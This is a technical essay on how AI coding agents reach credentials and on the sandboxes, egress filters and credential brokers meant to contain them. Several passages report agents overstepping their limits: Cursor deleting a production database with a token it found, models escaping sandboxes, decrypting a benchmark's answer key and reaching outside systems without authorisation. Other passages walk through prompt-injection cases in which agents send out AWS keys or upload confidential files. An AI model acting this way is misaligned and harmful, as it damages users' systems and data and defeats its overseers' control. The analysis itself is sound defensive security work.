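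The four causes are an instruction from a user that is harmful or the result of deception, text injected by an outsider, the agent's own overreach, and malware that uses an installed agent. Each can lead to the same request with the same valid credential, so the receiving service has little reason to refuse it. The records also look alike. Anthropic observes that after an injected instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The causes differ mainly in what could have stopped them earlier.

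### A prompt from a deceived employee

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic deceived an employee with an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and asked them to run an attached prompt. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its set-up steps included reading the file that holds the user's AWS keys, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address. The employee started Claude Code with the prompt. In 25 repetitions of the prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

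That is a 96% success rate for one well-made prompt once somebody has run it. The exercise doesn't show how many employees would fall for the email, or how often a clumsier prompt would succeed.

Anthropic's defences in the model layer rely on the user's intent. If a user asks for a summary of a README and the agent starts reading cloud keys, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious) can detect the mismatch. In the exercise, the user asked for the file and the upload in their own message, so Claude's actions matched the request. The evidence of deception was in the email, which Claude had not seen. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

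That comparison may be too generous, since a careful contractor might ask why a setup step sends keys to a stranger's server. A classifier could also flag any upload of a credentials file, whoever requested it. But it would then be relying on the action and its destination, and the encoding step could hide the keys from a filter that looks for their usual format.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment offers a dependable defence against this, through network rules that block the upload and file rules that keep the keys out of reach. A virtual machine with only the repository mounted would have kept this file from Claude. But in the running example, the developer copies the cloud keys into the virtual machine's environment variables, so an attacker would only have to ask for those instead.

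After the exercise, staff shared the prompt on Slack, the company's chat service, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Success rates for injected text

Model developers have made more progress against instructions that arrive in files and web pages. Several of the published figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which tests how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

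| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder, and those for Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic. In the Opus 4.7 test, attackers could adapt each attempt to earlier failures. The other two rows come from a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). According to the same passage, within 15 attempts attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model not made by Anthropic, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

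TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat and, on average, 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that agents processed. The Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 did slightly better against the hidden attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%. Gray Swan's benchmark, however, ranked Sol as the most robust of the GPT-5.6 models, so success rates are hard to interpret without knowing which test produced them.

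The number of attempts matters as well. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.5, a 4.7% chance of a successful attack per attempt would give a more than 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, but the benchmark recorded 63%. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An attacker who plants text in a popular project gets another attempt each time a new agent reads it. At a success rate of 0.2% per reading, the attack would succeed against an average of two in a thousand agents, although ordinary planted text is probably less effective than a benchmark's attacks.

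The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers. Yet in tests of coding and computer use without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, so resistance to prompt injection evidently does not guarantee that a model will refuse a harmful user.

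### Filtering what the agent reads or removing what it holds

Goel tested a GPT-5.1 agent in four scenarios, each with its own defence. The results allow a rough comparison between defences that inspect text and defences that reduce authority. The agent could read and write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a pipeline (an automated series of build steps). Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent acted beyond its task, for example by using a powerful tool unnecessarily, reading a secret or sending data out.

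| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs only file tools but also has a shell | A list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 and 6 |
| Repository files contain planted instructions | A content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
| The environment contains secrets | Removal of the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
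| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |

The content filter performed worst. Goel explains that planted instructions related to the task are hard to tell from legitimate project text. The filter also added 3,219 seconds to the recorded running time, because the agent kept trying to work around the filtered content. Removing secrets from the environment added 23 seconds.

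With ten runs per condition, the fall from nine unsafe runs to five could be chance, and a defence with no failures in ten runs could still have a true failure rate of about 26%. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a filter has to recognise each malicious sentence, while an agent cannot read a secret that isn't in its environment. The comparison favours removing secrets in one respect, because the agent could complete all ten tasks without them. Many real jobs need at least one credential, and Goel leaves testing such deployments to future work.

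### PocketOS's deleted database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The agent searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent a single request that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

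Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. He complains that every Railway token has complete control, with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disputes part of this in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and can restrict a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

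The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out that even a project token can do anything within its environment. Although Crane was therefore wrong that the tokens had no limits by environment, he was right that none could be limited to specific operations, so a token that could change a production domain could also delete a production volume.

A virtual machine would have prevented the deletion only if the token had stayed outside it, and Crane doesn't say whether the file containing the token was in the repository the agent was working on. If it was, mounting the repository would have made the token readable inside the virtual machine, and Railway would still have accepted the request. Giving the agent a staging-only token would not have been enough either while it could still read the broader one. PocketOS needed to keep the domain token where the agent could not read it.

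Afterwards, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. He treats this as a confession, but a model's account of its own earlier actions is weak evidence of why they happened. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user requested them, but the deletion was a web request to Railway. A sensible person would extend the rule to databases, but the software didn't enforce it even for Git commands. Crane argues that such instructions are only advice and that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits.

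Railway's design also determined how much damage the mistake did. Its dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. The backups appeared to vanish too, so Crane restored a copy that was three months old and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. It now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, so the same request would still cause an outage, but the customer could undo it.

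### The AWS outage and Kiro

An outage at Amazon has led to a dispute over whether to blame an agent or the access that people gave it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, the outage happened in mid-December 2025 and lasted about 13 hours. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the incident, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. Kiro then decided to delete and re-create an environment, according to the summary in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

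In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson also said, in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take.

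The two accounts differ more over blame than over how the outage happened. Amazon denies that AI caused it but doesn't say in its statement who or what made the change. If Kiro did, it inherited the authority to do so through the misconfigured role. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But a role can be too broad for an agent that would delete a working environment to fix a problem, even if it is tolerable for an engineer who would hesitate first.

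The statement doesn't list the role's permissions, so outsiders cannot judge how far they exceeded what the job required. Running Kiro in a virtual machine would not have prevented the change if Kiro could still use the role, because the change took place in AWS's own systems. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for production access, which limits what both people and agents can do with their permissions.

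### Overreach in Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic argues that better models do not necessarily reduce the risk of overreach, because they misread fewer situations but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. They have also recognised the benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key. A classifier that checks actions in Claude Code catches about 83% of such overeager behaviour before it takes effect.

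Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS used, had already described "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic's later report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), groups newer cases into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

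The data cases resemble what happened at PocketOS, but getting past a demand for a token doesn't necessarily mean using someone else's token. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact from the cases it has found, and withheld the details to protect the organisations, some of which are US government agencies. PocketOS is therefore the clearer example of an agent using a credential it found rather than one it was given.

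Agents can also go beyond the access they inherit. OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 accessed the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

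### The s1ngularity attack

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Nx is a build tool with about six million installations a week. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for data and send it out.

The attacker first stole the token that Nx used for publishing. *S1ngularity*, the Nx project's account by Strumpflohner, traces the theft to an automated workflow that handled text from strangers' pull requests while holding the repository's permissions, which made it a confused deputy. Anyone with the token could publish new versions without going through the project's release process. The malicious versions stayed available for about four hours by Nx's count, or just over five by Kurmi's.

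When a developer installed one, a script ran with the developer's authority. It collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens directly. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found any, it started them with approval prompts switched off and asked them to list files that might hold secrets. It then published what it had collected in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

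Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how much the agents contributed, using data from more than 1,000 of the 1,700-plus users whose secrets leaked. About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because its default settings confined it to the workspace folder. Other searches covered only Nx's directory and returned harmless files. The agents helped extract data in fewer than a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files leaked in Wiz's sample contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets.

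The part of the script that did not use AI tools did far more harm. According to reports on the attack, it exposed more than 2,000 unique, verified secrets in all. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands of valid credentials in those repositories, which could enable further attacks. The AI tools made the malware more novel but less reliable, because a missing login, an empty account or a refusal could stop them. Such failures may become less common as agents are more widely used and better configured, so the AI tools' low yield in 2025 is a poor guide to later attacks.

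Installing Nx in a virtual machine with only the repository mounted would have kept the script away from the home folder and from any agent installed on the host. It would not have protected a GitHub token copied into the virtual machine. A network rule that allowed GitHub might not have stopped the upload, because the stolen data went to GitHub. A sandbox on the victim's computer could not have prevented the later exposure of private repositories, because the attacker no longer needed that computer.

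Faster revocation could have limited that later damage. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Over 40% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid when Wiz published its analysis.

Nx replaced its npm publishing tokens with npm's trusted publishing system, which links the registry to the project's repository and build pipeline, so the pipeline no longer needs a stored token that an attacker could steal. A person must also approve each publication with a second login factor. Strumpflohner says the critical mistake was a design that let anyone who gained access to the repository publish to npm.

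## Keeping credentials outside the virtual machine

Nx could stop storing a publishing token because npm offered another way to prove where a package came from, but many services accept only a key or token. For these services, a credential broker outside the guest can hold the real credential and add it to the requests it approves, so the guest can use the credential without containing it. The AgentCore attacks illustrate the need for a broker. The microVM's isolation held, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, but the role's credentials were readable inside it.

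### One model call and one Git push

Suppose an agent loop in a Docker sandbox has to call Anthropic's model. Such programs often won't start without a key, so Docker supplies a dummy value, such as "proxy-managed". The loop puts this value in the authentication header of its request to api.anthropic.com, and a proxy on the host intercepts the request. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy determines whether the request matches a service declared in the agent's configuration, which header to write, and what value to put there. It looks up the real key on the host, replaces the dummy value with it, and forwards the request. The model's reply comes back through the proxy and doesn't contain the key.

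The broker also has to identify which sandbox sent a request, because a developer may let only some sandboxes use a credential. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that gives each virtual machine its own proxy, so the connection identifies the sender. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents in its cloud, gives each sandbox its own token for the service's network proxy. Pluto Security (2026) tried to use one sandbox's token from another sandbox, and the proxy refused it.

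A Git push over HTTPS takes at least two requests to github.com. Git first requests a list of the repository's branches, then uploads the new commits. If the first request has no login, GitHub rejects it, and Git requests the token from a credential helper. A broker that adds the token to both requests makes the helper unnecessary. Git normally encodes the username and token together in a request header, so a broker that searches for a placeholder (a dummy value that stands for one particular secret) has to decode the header first. A broker that overwrites the whole header can skip this step.

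A credential can also leak through the reply, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages. Tracekit Box searches replies from the services that receive a secret and blanks out the secret, including several encoded forms of it. It requests uncompressed replies from those services so that it can search them. But a broker can only remove values it already has, so if an agent uses a cloud key to create a second key, the broker won't remove the new key from the reply.

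### Opening encrypted connections

HTTPS encrypts a request between the program that sends it and the service that receives it, so a broker in the middle cannot add a header without first decrypting the request. To do that, it has to terminate the agent's encrypted connection and open a second one to the real service. Lens' *Credential Bindings* documents one such broker, which checks the destination against its policy, terminates the agent's connection using a short-lived certificate from the sandbox's own certificate authority, and then adds the credential.

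A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain. Programs accept it if they trust the authority that signed it. No public authority would give a broker a certificate for github.com, so whoever builds the guest adds the broker's own authority to the guest's trusted list. Programs in the guest then accept the broker as GitHub. The host's programs should not trust this authority, because anyone who obtained its private key could impersonate websites to them. Tracekit Box creates a separate authority for each virtual machine and limits it to the domains that receive a secret.

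The guest can no longer check the real service's certificate, so the broker must. If the broker skipped this check, it could send the real token to an impostor.

When a broker decrypts connections, whoever runs it can read the code and prompts that pass through it, as well as the credentials. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's cloud sandboxes decrypt all their encrypted traffic, so Anthropic could also see any token that a customer had written into a request. Decryption also breaks some programs that accept only one specific certificate. Tracekit Box reduces these problems by decrypting, by default, only the HTTPS connections that may carry a secret. For other HTTPS traffic, it can read only the destination's name and port.

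### Where each design keeps the secret

Some designs avoid interception by having the agent ask a service outside the sandbox to perform an operation. The service then makes the authenticated request itself.

| Design | Where the real credential stays | What the guest holds | What makes the authenticated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes on the developer's computer | The host's keychain, or a file on Linux hosts without one | A dummy value or placeholder | The proxy on the host, which completes the guest's request |
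| Tracekit Box | The host | A random placeholder for each secret | The proxy on the host, which completes the guest's request |
| Cowork's local sessions | The host's keychain | A token for that session, with reduced permissions | The guest, using the session token |
| Connectors in Cowork's cloud sessions | Anthropic's servers | Session tokens that expire within hours | Anthropic's servers |
| Tool servers in Managed Agents | A vault outside the sandbox | A token for the network proxy | A separate proxy that reads the vault |
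| Git in Managed Agents | Anthropic does not specify | A Git remote already set up with access | Git, started in the sandbox |

Docker's defaults allow more access than one task needs. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* warns that a stored secret is available to every sandbox the developer creates afterwards unless they tie it to one. Docker also suggests getting the GitHub token from the developer's own command-line login, which usually covers every repository the developer can use. On Linux computers without a keychain, the secrets go into a file that any process with the developer's user ID can read. If a third-party agent uses OAuth, a common way to sign in through a browser, and the user signs in from inside the sandbox, the login bypasses the broker and the real token ends up in the sandbox.

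The host's SSH agent is also a broker, and Docker automatically forwards it into the sandbox if it is running. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”* adds that Docker's network rules must still allow the server's address and port.

Cowork's session token is a real credential, unlike a placeholder, which is useless without the broker. The token permits less than the user's own login, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting that login. A proxy inside the virtual machine passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry this token, but an intruder with root access to the virtual machine might be able to change the proxy. In cloud sessions, by contrast, Anthropic says the tokens for connectors, which link Claude to services such as email, never enter the sandbox.

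Managed Agents originally kept the agent loop, the credentials and the code Claude wrote in one container. A prompt injection could expose the tokens just by getting Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who had them could start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* considers narrower tokens as a remedy but objects that they rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with them, which may fail as models improve. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the container and put the credentials for tool servers in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy uses a token tied to the session to find the right credential and then calls the outside service, so neither the container nor the agent loop receives the credential.

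Anthropic's objection also applies to the vault, because a model that finds an unexpected use for a limited token can find the same use for a tool that holds one. The vault does prevent the model or an attacker from taking the token elsewhere, so the two measures address different risks and customers need both.

Pluto Security calls the vault the platform's strongest security property. Its April 2026 tests also showed that customers can easily lose that protection by putting a token in an environment variable or a mounted file instead. Any process in the sandbox could also read the token for the network proxy. That token was valid for four hours, and Pluto could not reuse it elsewhere, but it contained the organisation's ID and a list of every destination the sandbox could contact. An attacker could use that list to choose where to send stolen data. Pluto recommends a token that contains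 no readable information.

Anthropic handles Git separately. It uses a repository's access token to download the code when the sandbox starts and "wire it into the local git remote", the setting that tells Git where to push. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token. But this usually means writing the token into the repository's settings file, where any command could read it. Unless Anthropic stores it elsewhere, this protects the token less well than the vault does.

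### What the GitHub token can still do

In the running example, suppose the agent follows an instruction in a planted README to send the developer's GitHub token to a stranger. If the token is in an environment variable, the stranger gets access to 40 repositories for up to 90 days. With the token behind a broker, the stranger gets only a dummy value that GitHub rejects. The agent itself can reach at most those 40 repositories, and only until the developer deletes the sandbox when the job ends an hour later.

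Now suppose the README contains instructions to push a harmful change to another of the 40 repositories, or to copy private code into a public one. The agent follows them by sending an ordinary request to GitHub. The broker recognises the destination and adds the token, so GitHub accepts the change. Keeping the token out of the guest doesn't prevent this, because the stranger can use the token's access through the agent without having the token.

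The broker is a confused deputy in this case. It applies the developer's authority to any matching request, whether the request came from the agent's own work or from a stranger's instruction. In the formula for the agent's reach, the set C stays the same size as long as the sandbox can use the broker. The model API key has the same weakness, because any command in the guest can send model calls through the proxy at the developer's expense.

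Some effects also last longer than the hour. If the token can manage a GitHub repository's keys, the agent could add its own login key to the repository, as it could to a server through a forwarded SSH connection.

An agent can still obtain the real secret if the broker replaces placeholders too freely. Docker's custom secrets, an experimental feature, replace a placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved domain, including the body, where some services expect the secret. If the approved service stores text, an agent could post a comment containing the placeholder. The proxy would insert the real secret, and the agent could then read it in the published comment. Tracekit Box allows the replacement in only one header and blocks the placeholder elsewhere in traffic it reads. Docker recommends using its ordinary stored secrets, which go only into headers, wherever they suit the service.

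A broker could apply stricter rules because it reads the whole request. The address of a Git push includes the repository name, so a rule could allow the one repository and refuse the other 39. The branch name is in the request body, so the broker would have to interpret Git's own format to enforce a rule about branches. The credential rules that Docker and Ghosh describe specify only the destination and where the secret goes in the request. A developer who uses either one has to rely on the token's own permissions for any other limits.

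For a single pull request, the developer can also withhold the token. Docker's clone mode lets the developer fetch the agent's commits and push them from the host. This takes the developer a minute per job, but it becomes impractical when agents work unattended overnight, which is when a broker is most useful.

### CVE-2026-136998

A broker protects a key only if nobody can change where the broker sends it. Docker Sandboxes had a flaw that allowed such a change until 30 November 2026.

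Docker packages agents with their guardrails in kits (Help Net Security, *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails*, 2026). A kit declares which services its agent uses, which domains should receive each credential, and which header the credential goes in. Docker builds some kits, and third parties publish others. When developers first run a third-party kit in the current format, Docker asks them to approve each credential and saves the approved domains in a file, in a record called a credential binding. According to Docker's documentation in August, the software asks again if a kit requests a domain that the binding does not cover.

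Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that it did not. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that on later runs, Docker checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not the destination. If an update to the kit replaced the service's domain with an attacker's server, Docker's proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer.

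According to Docker, a kit's installation commands run as root in the guest, so a malicious update could probably have sent the necessary request itself. An attacker did not have to deceive the agent or break out of the virtual machine. By default, Docker accepts kits only from its own registry, Docker Hub. This limits the possible sources but does not help if an attacker takes over the account of a publisher the developer trusts.

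The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 to just before 0.55.0. It involved 13 built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential, and PCQuest reports that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. That is weak reassurance, because Docker's log recorded only that a connection was allowed, not whether the proxy had added a key. A developer who updated a third-party kit while running an affected version cannot use that log alone to rule out theft, so replacing the credentials is safer.

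Docker had already written a similar check. NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*, a copy of Docker's release notes from June, describes a setting that dropped any credential whose domains the developer had not approved. Version 0.55.0 compares the actual destination with the approved ones, separately for API keys and OAuth logins, and ignores any binding that has no approved destination.

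The flaw shows why an approval has to cover more than the credential. If the developer approves only "use my Anthropic key", the kit controls where the key goes. If the approval also specifies the destination, the kit still controls how the broker handles the credential. For example, Docker's kits have an option that sends the real token from an OAuth login into the guest instead of masking it. An update could turn this option on without changing the credential or the domain, and code in the guest could then copy the token.

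A broker should therefore use credential c for destination d under configuration k only if

(c, d, k) ∈ A

where A is the set of combinations that the user has approved. A change to any of the three requires a new approval. The software can check this with a fingerprint, as it could for an approved project file. The fingerprint should cover only the kit's credential settings, so that unrelated updates don't add prompts.

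The published accounts of Docker's fix cover destinations but mention no other kit settings. Docker's August documentation says that third-party kits in an older format receive their declared credentials without a binding. Kits in the current format have a safer default. If no binding exists and nobody is present to approve one, the sandbox starts without the credential.

### Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box, which Ghosh released in October 2026, addresses the logging problem by recording, for each use of a secret, the secret's name and the host that received it. A reviewer could see from this record that an Anthropic key had gone to an unfamiliar server.

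Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM that has no network card and can communicate only through vsock, a direct channel to the host. A program on the host controls the exits, which Ghosh calls doors. Before this program starts a command, opens an outside connection or writes one of the agent's files to the repository, it requests a decision from a separate program called the signer. The signer also signs a record of what happened, including uses of secrets and the model calls that the proxy can read. Anyone with the exported file can use the signatures to check whether the record has been altered. If the signer stops responding, Box rejects all further requests.

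A connection to a destination outside the allowlist waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.

In the running example, Box would copy the repository's files into the guest, except .env and the .git folder, so neither the database password nor the old cloud key would be there. Box also will not start if a workspace file contains the value of a secret it is protecting. The agent's work returns as a patch, a list of file changes, which the developer applies on the host. Changes to build workflows, editor tasks and similar files require explicit consent.

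The operator ties each secret to exact hosts, either on the command line or in a settings file at the top of the repository. As with Docker's kits, anyone who edits that file can change where a secret goes. Box requires explicit consent before an agent's patch can alter it. A stranger's repository could presumably include a malicious version of the file, so a developer should read it before the first run.

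Ghosh tested the complete system with 13 checks on a real virtual machine, and all of them passed. In one, a server received the real secret in the correct header, while the guest had only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder in a different header. The checks took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the machine. Ghosh also carried out a demonstration run by hand, which produced 102 signed records covering 7 commands, 39 connections and one use of a GitHub token. Box refused two connections, one to a cloud metadata service.

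Ghosh's most informative results came from 15 fuzzing tests, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input to find errors. He found nine faults, all since fixed, including six in the network proxy. In the most serious, an unusually written request could make the proxy attach the real secret to a message addressed to another site, while the record named only the approved host. A broker can therefore introduce the leak it is meant to prevent, and a signed record of its decisions can be wrong even if nobody has altered it. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its own products, where the established isolation software held but the proxy Anthropic wrote failed.

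No published study has put a capable agent in Box and told it to escape or steal a key. Ghosh's 13 checks are scripted, and each covers one case. Ghosh has not measured how much the signer slows ordinary work. In every published run, the signer's key belonged to the user account that ran Box, so another program under that account could have forged records, although the agent could not. Box also does not yet use Firecracker's jailer, which confines the virtual machine software on the host in case an intruder breaks out of the guest.

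Ghosh compares Box with four other agent sandboxes and says that, as far as he knows, none of the four keeps credentials out of the sandbox while letting the agent use them. The comparison leaves out Docker Sandboxes, which does this. Box mainly adds the signed record and the file-by-file return of the agent's work.

Box records only what crosses the virtual machine's boundary. If an agent runs a script that starts a hundred other commands, Box records the first command and any connections the others make. Box also doesn't check what the agent sends to an allowed host. If the agent used the GitHub token to change the wrong repository, Box would add the token as usual and record the token's name and the host, but not the repository.

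## Network permissions as grants of authority

Box would let that change through because GitHub is on its egress allowlist, the list of network destinations a sandbox may contact. Each entry lets the agent do whatever the service at that destination allows it to do. A filter can block some of those actions only if it can read enough of each request.

### From a name lookup to a request

When a command in the guest downloads a file from github.com, it first sends the name to a DNS resolver, which returns the matching network address. It then connects to that address and sets up encryption through the TLS handshake. The handshake normally begins with the server's name in readable form, because one machine may serve many sites and has to choose the right certificate. The command sends its request last, and encryption hides the request's method (such as GET to read or POST to submit), path, headers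 and body.

| Step | What a filter can read | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The name | Whether a connection will follow, and what it will carry |
| Connection | The address and port | Which of the services at a shared address the command wants |
| TLS handshake | The server's name, as the command gives it | The path, the account, and the site named inside the request |
| Decrypted request | Everything in the request | Whether the user wanted it |

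Firewall rules based on IP addresses work poorly for cloud services because unrelated sites often share an address. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a filter for rented sandboxes that instead checks the site name in the TLS handshake. Traffic can still get past this filter if the handshake gives an allowed name while the encrypted request names another site on the same infrastructure. Many providers reject such mismatches, but Vercel's firewall doesn't by default. E2B, another sandbox provider, warns in *Internet access* of similar overlaps on storage services and content delivery networks.

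A guest could also give an allowed name while connecting to a different address it chose. The filter described in Modal's *Networking and security* prevents this by doing its own lookup of the name. Some programs encrypt the real name and show only a public one, and Modal blocks those connections unless the public name is on the list of allowed names.

To check anything more, a filter has to decrypt the connection, as a credential broker does. Vercel can then write the allowed site's name into every request. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, can compare each request's method and path with its rules, and it checks which program opened the connection. An example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets only the installers pip and uv reach the Python package registry. Other programs can't contact the registry directly, but a command could still reach it by running pip. The example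 also omits the setting that turns on inspection, so OpenShell passes the installers' traffic through without reading it.

### What a domain rule leaves open

According to Coder's *Rules engine documentation*, which covers a firewall for coding agents, a key that a rule omits matches every value. A rule that names only a domain d therefore permits

{d} × M × P × U

where M contains every method, P every path and U every account that the service accepts. A rule for github.com covers reading a public repository, creating a new one and commenting on a stranger's. Wildcards add further domains. Docker warns that its default list includes *.googleapis.com, which covers many Google services besides the AI ones.

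A request can carry anyone's credential, including one that a stranger has written into a document. The set U is easy to overlook because people tend to think of an agent's access in terms of the credentials they gave it.

### The Cowork file upload

Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so its allowlist included api.anthropic.com. That API also stores files for Anthropic's customers. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published by the security company PromptArmor two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, showed that this access could be used to exfiltrate files.

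In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and gave Claude another document to help it analyse them. This document contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to that account. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the estimate. No step required the user's approval.

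Cowork's egress proxy allowed the request because api.anthropic.com was on its list. The proxy's rule covered only the domain, and the attacker's key was valid, so neither the proxy nor the API blocked the request. The proxy applied its rule correctly, and the virtual machine worked as designed.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same route in Claude's chat product in October 2025. Underhill (2025), in *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*, traces it to a default network setting called "Package managers only". The setting also allowed access to Anthropic's API, so an administrator who relied on its name would have expected less access than it gave. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged Rehberger's report but left the route open, and Cowork inherited it.

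Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that this is unfair to people who don't program. In this attack, they would have had to recognise that an upload to Anthropic's own domain was suspicious. A model that better resists injections would make the attack less likely, but uploads to that domain would still be allowed. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but Opus 4.5, which is more resistant, also sent out customer records in a separate test.

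### A session check inside the guest

Anthropic fixed the flaw by using a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only API requests carrying the session's own token. In the notation above, this reduces U to one account, so an outsider's key no longer works. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address, since the API could otherwise relay traffic that the allowlist forbids.

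Anthropic put the check in the guest virtual machine, where the origin of a request is known, because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's software. This is a sound reason not to rely on the servers, but it doesn't rule out a proxy on the host, which could also identify the virtual machine and its token, as Docker's and Ghosh's brokers identify the sandbox behind each request.

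The difference matters if an intruder gains guest root. In PromptArmor's attack, Claude ran an ordinary upload command that needed no special privileges, so a proxy in the guest is enough to stop it. An intruder with guest root could presumably bypass the proxy, leaving only the destination check, which would still allow a request with an outsider's key. If the intruder also used SharedRoot's route to the Mac's files, they could have far more to upload than one folder.

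A companion check on the host would still work after that compromise. Anthropic could also give Cowork a separate hostname that accepts only session tokens, so that a simple destination rule outside the guest would provide most of the protection. This would follow Vercel's advice to allow narrow, single-purpose hostnames.

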